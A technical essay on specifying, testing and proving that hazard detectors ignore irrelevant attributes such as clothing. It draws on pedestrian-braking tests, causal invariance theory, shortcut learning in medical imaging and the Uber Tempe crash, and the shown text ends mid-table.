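# Checking that a hazard detector ignores irrelevant attributes: specification, testing and proof

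## Hazard detectors and reflective clothing: the problem in one example

A hazard detector is a program that takes in an image, a scan, a text or a sensor reading and reports whether something dangerous is present. Hospitals use them to look for tumours, airports to look for weapons in luggage, and carmakers to look for people in a car's path. Most current detectors are built with machine learning. Engineers collect many labelled examples and adjust the program's parameters until its answers agree with the labels, rather than writing rules for recognising, say, a pedestrian. This often works well, but it doesn't show which features of the examples the program relies on, some of which may have nothing to do with the danger.

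A person crossing a dark road is in the same danger in a black coat as in a reflective jacket, so a car that brakes for one should brake for the other. Clothing is therefore a nuisance attribute, meaning that it can vary without changing whether the hazard is present. In 2025 and 2026, two organisations published tests of automatic braking on nine production cars, and in most of the cars a change of clothing was enough to make the braking fail.

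### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A detector usually works in two steps. It first computes a score, which is higher the more the input resembles the hazards in its training examples. It then reports a hazard if the score reaches a fixed threshold. In a car, that report goes to the software that controls the brakes. Suppose that the threshold is 0.5, that a pedestrian in black scores 0.70, and that the same pedestrian with reflective strips on the sleeves and trousers scores 0.45. The strips have changed the decision, so the detector no longer reports a hazard. If they had lowered the score only to 0.55, the car would still have braked, even though the strips had affected the score.

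The detector misses a hazard when the score for a person in the road stays below the threshold, and it raises a false alarm when the score for a shadow or a road sign reaches it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed hazards, and lowering it does the opposite. The two errors differ in severity, because a missed pedestrian may die, while a false alarm makes the car brake hard on a clear road, which frightens the driver and may cause a rear-end collision.

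Let *p* be the probability that a hazard is present, *M* the harm from a miss and *F* the harm from a false alarm. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *F* if the car brakes and *p* × *M* if it does not, so braking is better whenever *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake at any probability above 1%. This assumes that the score is an accurate probability, which it often is not. A designer also cannot just push the threshold towards zero, because the camera delivers many images a second, nearly all of them of a road with nobody in the way, and even a tiny rate of false alarms per image would make the car unusable.

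### Specification, test and proof

A specification is a statement of what a system must do, exact enough that any given behaviour either satisfies it or breaks it. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes it mathematically as a relationship that must hold between the inputs and outputs of a neural network, the kind of learned program behind most image detectors. A first attempt for clothing might require the detector to make the same decision for any two images that show the same scene and differ only in what the pedestrian wears. The specification also needs an operating domain, the conditions in which the manufacturer intends the detector to work, such as paved roads by day and night at up to a certain speed. Without one, nobody can say whether a failure in thick fog breaks the specification.

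Testing a detector means choosing some inputs, running the detector on them and comparing the results with the specification. If the specification allows no exceptions, a single bad result shows that the detector violates it. Good results show only that the detector behaved correctly on the inputs tested. Any conclusion about other inputs is an inference, whose strength depends on how the testers chose the inputs.

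A proof is a mathematical argument that the specification holds for every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody will ever try. For neural networks, a computer has to produce the argument, typically by calculating limits that the network's output cannot exceed for any input in the set. This is called formal verification. In 2019, Kohli and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind called for algorithms that could prove a model's predictions consistent with a specification for all possible inputs. But somebody must first describe the set in mathematical terms, which is much easier for "every image within a small change in brightness of this one" than for "every image of this person in other clothes".

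The difference between testing and proof matters because a detector that works on most inputs may not work on all of them. Developers normally test a detector on examples held back from training and report the share it gets right, which is a claim about most inputs. Suppose one pedestrian in a thousand is a road worker in reflective gear, and a detector misses every one of them but makes no other mistakes. It is right 99.9% of the time, yet it puts every road worker at risk. Kohli and colleagues describe a real case of this pattern in another field, where software agents navigating three-dimensional mazes matched human performance on average but failed completely on some surprisingly simple mazes.

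### The IIHS tests of January 2025

Automatic emergency braking with pedestrian detection reduces police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27%, but earlier work found no such benefit on unlit roads at night. Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in darkness. Kidd and Spivey (2025) studied this problem at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. Their paper, *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, examines whether street lighting or more conspicuous clothing helps the systems as it helps human drivers.

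They used three small SUVs of model year 2023: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. All three had forward-facing cameras and two of them also had radar. Each car drove at 40 km/h towards a crosswalk while an adult mannequin crossed, in some runs from the near side of the road and in others from the far side. The mannequin wore one of four outfits:

- black clothing;
- black clothing with a retroreflective running jacket, made of material that sends light back towards its source and so shines in headlights;
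- black clothing with retroreflective strips, 3 cm wide, on the limbs and major joints, a pattern that helps human drivers to recognise a moving person;
- white clothing.

The road lighting at the crosswalk was 0, 10 or 20 lux; the US highway authority recommends 20. Two crossing directions, three lighting levels and four outfits made 24 conditions, all with low-beam headlights. Two more conditions paired the black clothing with high beams on the unlit road. Each car made up to three runs in each of the 26 conditions, and the researchers stopped early when two runs in a row gave a clear result, such as a speed reduction of no more than 3 km/h.

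The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of the 167 runs. The Honda hit it in 84% of its 55 runs, the Mazda in 88% of 59, and the Subaru in 2% of 53, which is a single run. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) breaks down the average speed reduction before impact as follows, where 100% means that the car stopped in time:

| Outfit | Road lighting | Honda | Mazda | Subaru |
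|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | none | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 31% | 100% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 84% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | none | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 0% | 58% | 100% |
| | 20 lux | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips | none | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| | 20 lux | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| White | none | 0% | 38% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 95% | 33% | 100% |
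| | 20 lux | 62% | 32% | 100% |
| Black, with high beams | none | 40% | 68% | 100% |

On the unlit road, with low beams, the Honda did not brake for the mannequin in black, so its failure to brake for the jacket or the strips is not evidence about the effect of clothing. We can conclude that reflective clothing does harm only where the car did brake for the black-clad mannequin under the same lighting. For the Honda, that leaves the runs at 10 lux, where the reduction fell from 9% to zero, and the runs at 20 lux, where it fell from 39% to zero. On the unlit road the Honda treated all four outfits alike, by braking for none of them, so it would have passed a specification that required only equal treatment.

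The Mazda's results are easier to interpret because it braked to some degree for the mannequin in black at every lighting level. With the strips added, it did not brake at any level, even at 20 lux, where it had shed 84% of its speed for plain black. The jacket improved braking on the unlit road and at 10 lux but worsened it at 20 lux, so a test at only one lighting level would have missed one of these effects.

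The Subaru stopped in every run except one, in which the mannequin wore the strips at 10 lux. According to IIHS, the car slowed by more than 80% even in that run. This is hard to reconcile with the average speed reduction of 98% that Kidd and Spivey report for the car over 53 runs. If it stopped in 52 of them, it can have slowed by about 20% at most in the other. The 82% in the table is probably an average over several runs, including one in which the car slowed much less.

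Kidd and Spivey ran no inferential statistics, which estimate how far a difference could be due to chance, because they had only three cars, which behaved very differently. Each low-beam figure in the table combines the two crossing directions and comes from six runs at most, often fewer. The zeros for the strips are consistent across two cars and three lighting levels, and the contrast with black clothing is very large for the Mazda at 20 lux. A difference such as that between the Honda's 95% and 62% for white clothing, with the worse result under the brighter light, could be due to the lighting or to ordinary variation between runs.

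Two features of the design also limit what the study can show about the detectors themselves. First, the researchers measured the car's speed, and a car that fails to slow may have missed the pedestrian or recognised the pedestrian too late. Second, all 26 conditions included a mannequin, so the study measured missed hazards but not false alarms. The Subaru's good record therefore does not show how often the car would brake for an empty crosswalk.

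Kidd and Spivey call the cause unclear, but they suggest that the systems may have treated strips on black cloth as separate segments instead of a whole human form. They note that real workwear has its strips on bright fluorescent fabric, which might keep the outline of the body intact, and they leave that question to later research.

### The ADAC test of October 2026

ADAC, the German motoring club, tested real workwear in a study published in October 2026. Its release, reprinted by the news site SAZ Aktuell, lists six cars: a Mercedes CLA, a Tesla Model Y, a BYD Seal, a Hyundai Tucson, a Dacia Duster and an Opel Astra. Some rely on cameras alone and others combine camera and radar, according to Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí*.

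The testers first drove each car in the dark towards an adult dummy and a child dummy without warning clothing, at various speeds. For each scenario, they noted the highest speed at which the car avoided a collision, then repeated the test at that speed with different clothing on the dummy. This avoids the problem with the Honda's zeros, since every car starts from a success and a collision is a change for the worse. However, the cars cannot be ranked against one another, because each drove at its own speed.

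All six cars avoided hitting the adult dummy when it wore an ordinary high-visibility vest. When it wore the standard workwear of builders, police and ambulance crews, nearly all of them failed to detect it or detected it far too late to brake. All six had detected the child in dark clothing, but only the Mercedes detected the child running into the road from behind a parked car in reflective clothing and with a school bag. Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht* reports that the Mercedes warned too late or braked only partly for the adult in workwear.

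ADAC's release gives neither the speeds nor the number of runs. The number of runs matters because a car tested at the highest speed it can manage may stop in one run and fail in the next under the same conditions, so a single failure at that speed would be weak evidence. Failures in nearly all of the cars, with two different dummies, are much harder to attribute to chance. The child comparison is also weaker because ADAC describes it as dark clothing against reflective clothing with a school bag. If the dummy had the bag only with the reflective clothing, the bag may account for some of the effect.

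ADAC believes that the fault lies less in the sensors than in the software that classifies road users, and that updates could often correct it. A spokesman quoted in wallstreet-online's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung* said that the club's experts suspect reflective strips close to the ground, such as those on work trousers or a child's clothes. This would explain why the vest did no harm. But it is a conjecture, and Auto.cz notes that ADAC did not establish the cause for any individual car. The explanation also does not fit the earlier American results very well, because the Honda failed to brake for a reflective jacket worn over plain black trousers, with no reflector near the ground.

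The club still advises parents to send their children to school in reflective clothing, because the protection of being visible to human drivers far outweighs the danger from a failing brake assistant. It wants the manufacturers to correct their systems, which goes beyond what the law or the Euro NCAP crash-test protocols require.

Suppose a manufacturer does so, repeats ADAC's runs, and finds that its car now stops for the workwear and for the child. The manufacturer might well announce that clothing no longer makes a difference. But all six cars had stopped for the vest, so a tester who had tried only the vest could have announced the same thing about all of them. What would justify the claim that a detector ignores clothing?

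## Which attributes should not affect the decision, and why

Before a manufacturer can claim that its detector ignores clothing, it has to say why the detector should do so and which other attributes it should ignore. The obvious criterion, irrelevance to the hazard, has at least three meanings, and an attribute can be irrelevant in one sense but highly relevant in another.

### Three senses of irrelevance

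An attribute is causally irrelevant to a hazard if changing it would not change the hazard and the hazard does not produce it. Clothing is one example, and a pen mark beside a mole is another, because wiping off the mark does not change the mole. Without the second condition, every symptom of a hazard would count as irrelevant. Blowing away smoke does not put out a fire, for example, yet a smoke alarm should respond to smoke.

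An attribute is statistically irrelevant if knowing it does not help predict the hazard. This depends on the population. If the surgeons at one hospital draw on the skin around suspicious moles before removing them, a pen mark predicts melanoma in that hospital's photographs, although ink plays no part in the disease. At a hospital where surgeons mark every mole, it predicts nothing. An attribute that does affect the hazard can also be statistically irrelevant. Ice makes a skid more likely, but if drivers slow down enough on icy days, accident records may show no link between ice and skidding.

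In the third, stipulated sense, an attribute is irrelevant because a rule forbids the detector to use it, whatever its causal role or predictive value. A hospital might decide that a program for reading scans must not use a patient's ethnicity, even if the disease is more common in some groups. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists the EU's AI Act, guidelines from the World Health Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical devices among the frameworks that stress robustness and fairness. But a general requirement of fairness does not specify which attributes are forbidden, so somebody still has to choose them.

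A detector for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, should ignore chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to let air out of the chest of a patient with the condition. In archives of chest X-rays, a drain is a strong predictor of pneumothorax, although its causal effect is the opposite, because it helps the lung to expand again. The detector should exclude it because a patient with a drain has normally been diagnosed already, and the hospital wants to find the patients who have not.

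### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned the causal sense into a mathematical condition on the detector. Let *X* be the input, *Y* the truth about the hazard and *Z* the attribute. *X*(*z*) stands for the input that the detector would have received if *Z* had taken the value *z* and everything else had stayed the same. A detector *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

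*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′))

for every pair of values *z* and *z*′, apart from exceptions with a total probability of zero. For a mole and a pen mark, the two inputs are photographs of the same mole, at the same moment and in the same light, with and without the ink.

Normally only one of those photographs exists, so nobody can check the condition directly on an ordinary collection of images. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out what pattern an invariant detector's scores must show in data that people do have. The pattern depends on what causes what. For the mole, the diagram is

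malignancy → photograph ← pen mark

with a dashed line between malignancy and pen mark, for an association in which neither causes the other. Such an association may come from a common cause, which statisticians call confounding. A surgical clinic, for example, may see more melanomas than a family doctor and also mark more skin. It may also come from selection, for instance if an archive keeps photographs of harmless moles only when nobody has drawn on them.

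Veitch and colleagues call this structure anti-causal, because the detector infers a cause from its effect, the photograph. Most detectors that examine images have this structure. In the causal structure, the input affects the outcome. Their example is a program that predicts from the text of a product review how many readers will vote it helpful. A hazard detector that predicts boiler failure from the boiler's pressure and temperature would also have the causal structure.

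| Causal structure | Independence that an invariant detector must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Anti-causal: the hazard shapes the input | *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z* given *Y* |
| Causal, with possible confounding but no selection | *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z* |
| Causal, with possible selection but no confounding, and a purely spurious association | *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z* given *Y* |

An association between an attribute and the hazard is purely spurious if, once we know the attribute and the part of the input it does not influence, the rest of the input contains no further information about the hazard.

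For the mole, the condition in the top row requires malignant moles to have the same distribution of scores with and without pen marks, and the same for harmless moles. Error rates within each class are then equal for marked and unmarked moles, but the number of alarms can differ. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 marked moles are malignant and only 50 of 1,000 unmarked ones. A perfect detector raises 300 alarms in the first group and 50 in the second. It satisfies the condition for the anti-causal structure but violates *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z*, so a developer who imposed *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z* would force it to make mistakes.

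Veitch and colleagues observed a similar effect when they trained BERT, a language model, to predict the scores of clothing reviews. They altered the words "the" and "a" to carry an artificial attribute, then changed the attribute and measured the share of predictions that changed with it. Penalising violations of the matching condition during training reduced that share to 1.4%. With the mismatched condition, the share was 2.8% at best and accuracy fell. In another experiment, on unaltered reviews with an anti-causal structure, the mismatched condition made the model more sensitive to the attribute.

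Even the right condition is necessary but not sufficient for invariance, because it only constrains distributions, not the result in each individual case. Suppose ink markings raise the scores of 50 melanomas above the threshold and lower the scores of 50 others below it. The detector still finds the same share of marked and unmarked melanomas, even though the ink changed the result for 100 patients.

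### Shortcut learning

A detector can use any feature that accompanies the hazard in the training examples to match the labels. Researchers call it shortcut learning when the detector relies on a feature that does not indicate the hazard in other settings.

*Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a 2019 finding by Winkler and colleagues that a model for telling moles from melanomas rated several benign moles as more suspicious when there were pen marks on the skin beside them. Its specificity, the share of harmless cases that it correctly clears, fell significantly. Such errors can lead to needless operations. *Ensuring medical AI safety* reports that plasters appear mostly beside benign lesions, so models learn to associate them with benign results. A model that has learned this can miss a cancer with a plaster beside it.

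DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) give a more extreme example in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They rebuilt the kind of detector that other groups had been publishing, using 408 X-rays of infected patients from scientific papers and other web sources, and 112,120 X-rays of other patients from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the sources, including the style of the letter that marks the patient's left or right side, was therefore correlated with the disease. The detector did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

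DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between positive and negative images to test whether they affected the predictions. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative images lowered them. The effect was significantly larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size. They also trained a detector on images from a single Spanish region, hoping it would learn fewer shortcuts, but its performance also fell on outside data. They warn that testing at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there, such as the patient's position in the image.

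The evidence on chest drains is harder to interpret. Researchers usually measure performance with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a pneumothorax detector achieved 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested six newer models, which learn from images together with text, on 25,596 images from the same public dataset, and all six did better on images with drains.

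Pedersen and colleagues took one of those six, MedCLIP, and trained simple classifiers on its internal representation of the images. The gap was much smaller, with 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for those without. But some of the drain labels came from another program, and three of the five images the researchers inspected by eye contained a drain despite the label "no drain". The comparison is also between different groups of patients, so if those with drains tend to have larger and more visible collapses, a gap can appear even in a detector that doesn't use the drain.

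*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes encoding a cue from relying on it. A model's internal representation may contain the make of the scanner without this affecting the diagnosis. To show that a model relies on a cue, researchers have to alter the cue, keep the clinical content fixed and see whether the prediction changes.

*Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Protserov, Repalo and colleagues, 2026) did this for keyhole surgery on the gallbladder. The model divides the camera image into zones where cutting is safe, zones where it is dangerous, and background. Experienced surgeons keep their instruments in the safe zone and point the light at it, so instrument position and lighting both predict the safe zone in nearly every recording. The researchers had 2,627 labelled images from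 289 operations at 136 institutions. They also selected 23 short video fragments and took from each 50 pairs of frames in which the instruments had moved but the rest of the scene had hardly changed.

A model that ignored the instruments should have predicted almost the same zones in both frames of a pair. The average agreement was 0.87, where 1 means identical zones, and it fell to 0.67 in the worst video. Other small differences between the frames may explain part of the shortfall. When the researchers simulated extra light inside the predicted safe zone, 5% of the pixels that the model had classified as dangerous changed to safe, which could lead a surgeon to cut in the wrong place.

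Protserov and colleagues then trained new models on images with instruments pasted at random positions or patches of light added. Agreement rose to 0.91 with two pasted instruments per image, and the 5% fell to 1.5% with the patches of light. Accuracy on the ordinary test images hardly changed, because those images came from the same kind of surgeon and contained the same shortcuts, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would have missed both the fault and the improvement.

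People cannot compile a complete list of nuisance attributes just by looking at the images, because some cues are invisible to them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that neural networks can predict a patient's race from several types of medical image in which human experts see no sign of it.

### The argument for invariance

None of this yet proves that a detector *should* ignore a causally irrelevant attribute. For clothing, the argument runs as follows:

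1. What justifies emergency braking is a person in the car's path.
2. Clothing does not change whether a person is in the path.
3. Any correlation between clothing and pedestrians in the training images can change once the car is on the road.
4. Missing a pedestrian is far worse than a false alarm.
5. The misses would fall on the people whose clothing was unusual in the training images.

So the decision to brake should not change with clothing.

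Clothing cannot itself be a reason to brake, because it does not cause anyone to be in the road. But it could still be a clue, as a ball rolling into the street is a clue that a child may follow. If the correlation never changed, a detector that used the clue would make fewer mistakes than one that ignored it. Whether a detector should use such a clue therefore depends largely on whether the correlation is stable, and in the medical studies it often was not.

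Veitch and colleagues tested this by varying the link between the sentiment of product reviews and the label to be predicted. Ordinary models became much less accurate as the strength of the link moved away from its level in training, and on one task they did worse than chance. Models trained towards invariance lost much less accuracy. They were somewhat less accurate than ordinary models when the link stayed as it was in training, because they had given up a clue that still worked.

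The serious harm from missing a hazard is a reason to accept the accuracy lost by ignoring an attribute, but only when the attribute lowers the score of a real hazard. A pen mark that raises the score of a harmless mole causes a false alarm instead, so the reason for ignoring the mark has to be that it is an unreliable clue.

The errors would also affect some groups, such as road workers, more than others. Many road workers have to wear reflective clothing for their jobs. Protserov and colleagues expect a similar problem in surgery, because trainees and surgeons in poorly equipped hospitals may handle instruments and lights differently from the experts in the recordings. They predict this from the mechanism and have not tested the model with such surgeons.

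### Context as evidence

A statistician would object that context is evidence, and that a detector makes worse decisions when it ignores evidence. Pedestrians are more common near crossings, for example, so on this view a car's detector should take nearby crossings into account.

Suppose a pedestrian is in the car's path in 1 of every 100 camera frames near a crossing, and in 1 of every 10,000 elsewhere. The strength of the evidence in an image is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the image is if a pedestrian is there than if nobody is. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds of a pedestrian before seeing the image by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it. Near a crossing, the odds beforehand are 1 to 99, so an image with a ratio of 500 makes them 500 to 99, a probability of about 83%. Elsewhere, the odds beforehand are 1 to 9,999, so the same image makes them 500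 to 9,999, a probability of about 4.8%.

If the car brakes at a probability of 50%, it stops for this image only near the crossing. But if a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the threshold should be 1/101, or about 1%, and the car brakes in both places. With weaker evidence, the decisions part again:

| Likelihood ratio | Near a crossing | Elsewhere | Decision at a 50% threshold | Decision at a threshold of about 1% |
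|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 83% | 4.8% | brakes only near the crossing | brakes in both places |
| 20 | 17% | 0.2% | brakes in neither place | brakes only near the crossing |

At the lower threshold, the car should brake near a crossing whenever the ratio exceeds 0.99, and elsewhere whenever it exceeds about 100. Above 100, a detector could therefore ignore location without changing the decision. Between roughly 1 and 100, a range that would include many dim, distant or partly hidden figures, the car should brake only near a crossing.

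The loss can be large in that range. Suppose an image has a ratio of 20 and harm is measured in false alarms. Near the crossing, failing to brake has an expected harm of about 17, against 0.8 for braking. Elsewhere, braking has an expected harm of about 1, against 0.2 for driving on. A detector that must treat both places alike will make the more harmful choice in one of them. Invariance therefore reduces accuracy wherever the image evidence alone is too weak to show which choice is better. Better sensors reduce this loss because they leave fewer images in the range where the place matters.

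The calculation assumes that the frequencies are right. Suppose that on one stretch of road, far from any crossing but next to a bus stop, a pedestrian is in the path in 1 of every 500 frames. An image with a ratio of 20 then gives a probability of nearly 4%, and the car should brake. A detector that still assumes 1 in 10,000 calculates 0.2%, and the car does not brake. Whether the detector should use the place therefore depends partly on an empirical question, how well the frequencies in the training data match those on the road.

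Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, describe shortcut learning in these terms. Ordinary training fits each group's scores to the frequency of the disease in that group. If 75% of the training images with a drain show a collapsed lung, and 25% of those without a drain do, the drain alone multiplies the odds of a collapsed lung by nine. Their correction adjusts the scores as though the disease were equally common in both groups. If that common frequency is 50%, this means dividing the odds of each score by the odds of the disease in that patient's group. A score of 0.6 with a drain becomes 0.33, and a score of 0.4 without one becomes 0.67, so the patient without the drain now ranks higher.

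In the main experiment, 75% of the training X-rays with pneumothorax showed a drain. A standard network reached an AUROC of 0.995 on test images that fitted this pattern, but only 0.23, far worse than guessing, on images that broke it. After the correction, the AUROC was 0.73 on both. Giving up the drain therefore lowered performance on images where it was a good guide, but raised it on the rest. The test set contained only 100 images, though the researchers repeated the experiment ten times. The method also requires the program to know whether each new patient has a drain.

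Veitch and colleagues proved a more general result about all populations that share the same causal structure and overall hazard frequency, and can differ only in the non-causal link between attribute and hazard. If the association is purely spurious and some further conditions hold, the best invariant predictor also has the smallest loss in the worst of these populations. Otherwise, another predictor may do better in the worst population. An invariant predictor must discard any part of the input that the attribute influences, even a part that would be informative in every population.

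### Darkness, place and a second hazard

Darkness is an attribute of this kind. A person in the road is no safer at night, and darkness is causally irrelevant to whether somebody is in the path, but it changes the part of the image that shows the person. A scene that gives a likelihood ratio of 500 by day might give one of 20 at night. Under the thresholds above, a car away from a crossing would then rightly brake by day and drive on at night. A camera-based detector could make the two decisions agree by ignoring most of the evidence available in daylight, but that would make it worse by day and no better at night. A manufacturer can sensibly promise that the car as a whole will stop at night as it does by day, using stronger headlights, other sensors or a lower speed to make up for the lost evidence.

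In March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in the dark, at about 10 p.m., away from any crosswalk. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The woman became visible in the car's camera recordings only about 2 seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the site at night found the visibility considerably better than the recordings suggest. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, so darkness alone does not explain the failure.

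Uber's system classified the pedestrian first as a vehicle, then alternately as an unknown object and a vehicle, and later as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the program discarded her earlier positions and predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms, and the car was still travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit her.

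The NTSB found that the system never classified a woman crossing the road as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly, because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and Uber's design did not allow for jaywalkers. The system did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could predict from their movement that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

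The argument that context is evidence does not justify this design. In the worked case, a frequency of 1 in 10,000 makes a pedestrian unlikely, but strong evidence can still overcome it. Uber's rule came close to setting the probability at zero, which nothing the sensors detect can raise. The frequencies were not in doubt either, since the company's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests, and its cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times.

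The crash does not show how much the woman's position outside a crosswalk mattered, because the discarded positions and the braking delay also contributed, and there was no comparison run with her on a crosswalk. The NTSB named the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety management among the contributing factors. Uber later made jaywalking a possible goal for every pedestrian and stopped discarding earlier positions. In Uber's own simulation, the newer software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

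An attribute can also be irrelevant to one hazard but relevant to another. A wet road does not affect whether a person is in the car's path, but it can make the car skid. In chest X-rays, an enlarged heart is expected alongside oedema (fluid in the lungs), which usually results from poor heart function, but it has no such connection with a hernia.

Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, used an image generator to add one disease at a time to X-rays of patients without any findings, then ran several published detectors on the original and edited images. In every detector, adding one disease changed the scores for the others. Adding oedema, for example, changed the score for hernia. In one detector, added diseases raised the scores for pneumonia and oedema by 58 to 75 percentile points. Radiologists judged 93% of the images realistic, but they saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the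 images to which the generator was supposed to add only oedema, and in 35% to 50% of those with the other diseases. A higher score for an enlarged heart after adding oedema was therefore often correct.

Cooke and colleagues then trained a detector on real and edited images together. In most comparisons, it distinguished diseases better than a detector trained only on the real images, and it largely stopped reacting to unrelated diseases. But because each edited image had only one disease added, the detector tended to underestimate a disease when another was present. Oedema and an enlarged heart often occur together, so the detector should not lower its estimate of one because the other is present, though it is right to ignore the heart when detecting a hernia.

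## Stating the requirement as a property of the detector

A manufacturer that wants its detector to ignore clothing has to state the requirement precisely enough for a tester or a computer to check. "The detector ignores clothing" can mean several things, and a detector may satisfy one meaning while violating another.

### Partial specifications

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, assumes that engineers can completely specify what each piece of software must do. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, point out that nobody can do this for recognising pedestrians. A standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is very likely a pedestrian, but so is someone in a wheelchair whose head is hidden behind a post. The description also uses words such as "leg" and "torso", which are as hard to define for an array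 of pixels as "pedestrian". By their weighted count, about half of the standard's verification and testing methods are unusable without a specification, even if engineers can interpret the program.

Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose partial specifications, constraints that every input and output must satisfy but that do not settle the correct output for every input. One kind is an invariant, a change *g* to the input that leaves the output of the function *F* as it was:

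*F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*) for every input *I*.

Their examples include moving the contents of an image one pixel to the right and adding snow. The equation compares the detector's outputs on two inputs, so writing it requires a definition of *g* but not of a pedestrian. Defining *g* is much harder for a change of clothes than for a shift by one pixel.

### Four forms of the requirement

Let *s*(*x*) be the detector's score for the input *x*, and *t* the threshold. The decision *D*(*x*) is 1 ("hazard") if *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*, and 0 otherwise. The variation set *V*(*x*) contains all inputs that show the same case as *x* with only the nuisance attribute changed. If *x* is a photograph of a woman in a black coat on a crossing, *V*(*x*) contains the photographs of her in every other outfit, at the same spot and in the same pose and light. Ω is the set of all inputs in the operating domain.

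The local requirement concerns one chosen input *x*:

*D*(*x*′) = *D*(*x*) for every *x*′ in *V*(*x*).

In words, the detector makes the same decision about this woman on this crossing, whatever she wears. This property guarantees nothing about other people, or about the same woman one metre further on.

The global requirement extends this to the whole operating domain:

*D*(*x*′) = *D*(*x*) for every *x* in Ω and every *x*′ in *V*(*x*).

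Now the decision must be independent of clothing for every person the car could encounter in that domain. Seshia, Desai and colleagues call this semantic invariance in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, their survey of the properties that researchers have tried to specify. They divide the inputs into classes and require the same output throughout each class. Their example is a car detector whose output should not depend on the car's position or apparent size in the image.

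A third version limits the change in the score:

|*s*(*x*′) − *s*(*x*)| ≤ δ for every *x* in Ω and every *x*′ in *V*(*x*).

With δ = 0.05, no change of clothes may raise or lower anyone's score by more than 0.05. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) compares several definitions of robustness and counts the one used by Reluplex, a verification tool, among those that allow small differences in predictions.

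The last version allows exceptions but limits how often they occur:

P(*D*(*X*′) ≠ *D*(*X*)) ≤ α.

Here *X* is an input drawn at random from the operating domain and *X*′ is drawn at random from its variation set. With α = 0.0001, a random change of clothes on a random pedestrian changes the decision with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. This number is meaningful only once it is specified how the pedestrians and outfits are drawn. Suppose a detector finds everyone in black and in 19 other outfits, but nobody in a road worker's suit. If each *X* shows a person in black and *X*′ is equally likely to show that person in any of the 20 other outfits, the flip probability is 5%. Yet the detector would miss every pedestrian if they wore the road worker's suit. Seshia and colleagues describe a measure that would reveal this. It is called adversarial frequency, and it measures how often a network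 fails the local requirement, which would be 100% of the time here.

*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) found no agreed definition of "global robustness", so readers need to check the formula behind each published claim of it.

All four versions concern only the detector, not the car's behaviour. Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, recommends starting from the behaviour of the whole system. For emergency braking, the requirement might be that the car always keeps a minimum distance from any obstacle. A car that meets this requirement stops for people whatever they wear, even though the requirement does not mention clothing or the detector. In Seshia's braking example, some of the detector's mistakes were harmless and others led to a hazard. A flip in a single camera image may not matter if the detector finds the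 person in the next image, but a flip that lasts two seconds probably will.

### Unchanged decisions and unchanged scores

An unchanged decision does not imply an unchanged score, and a nearly unchanged score does not imply an unchanged decision. Take a threshold of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.05:

| Score in black | Score with strips | Within the tolerance? | Same decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
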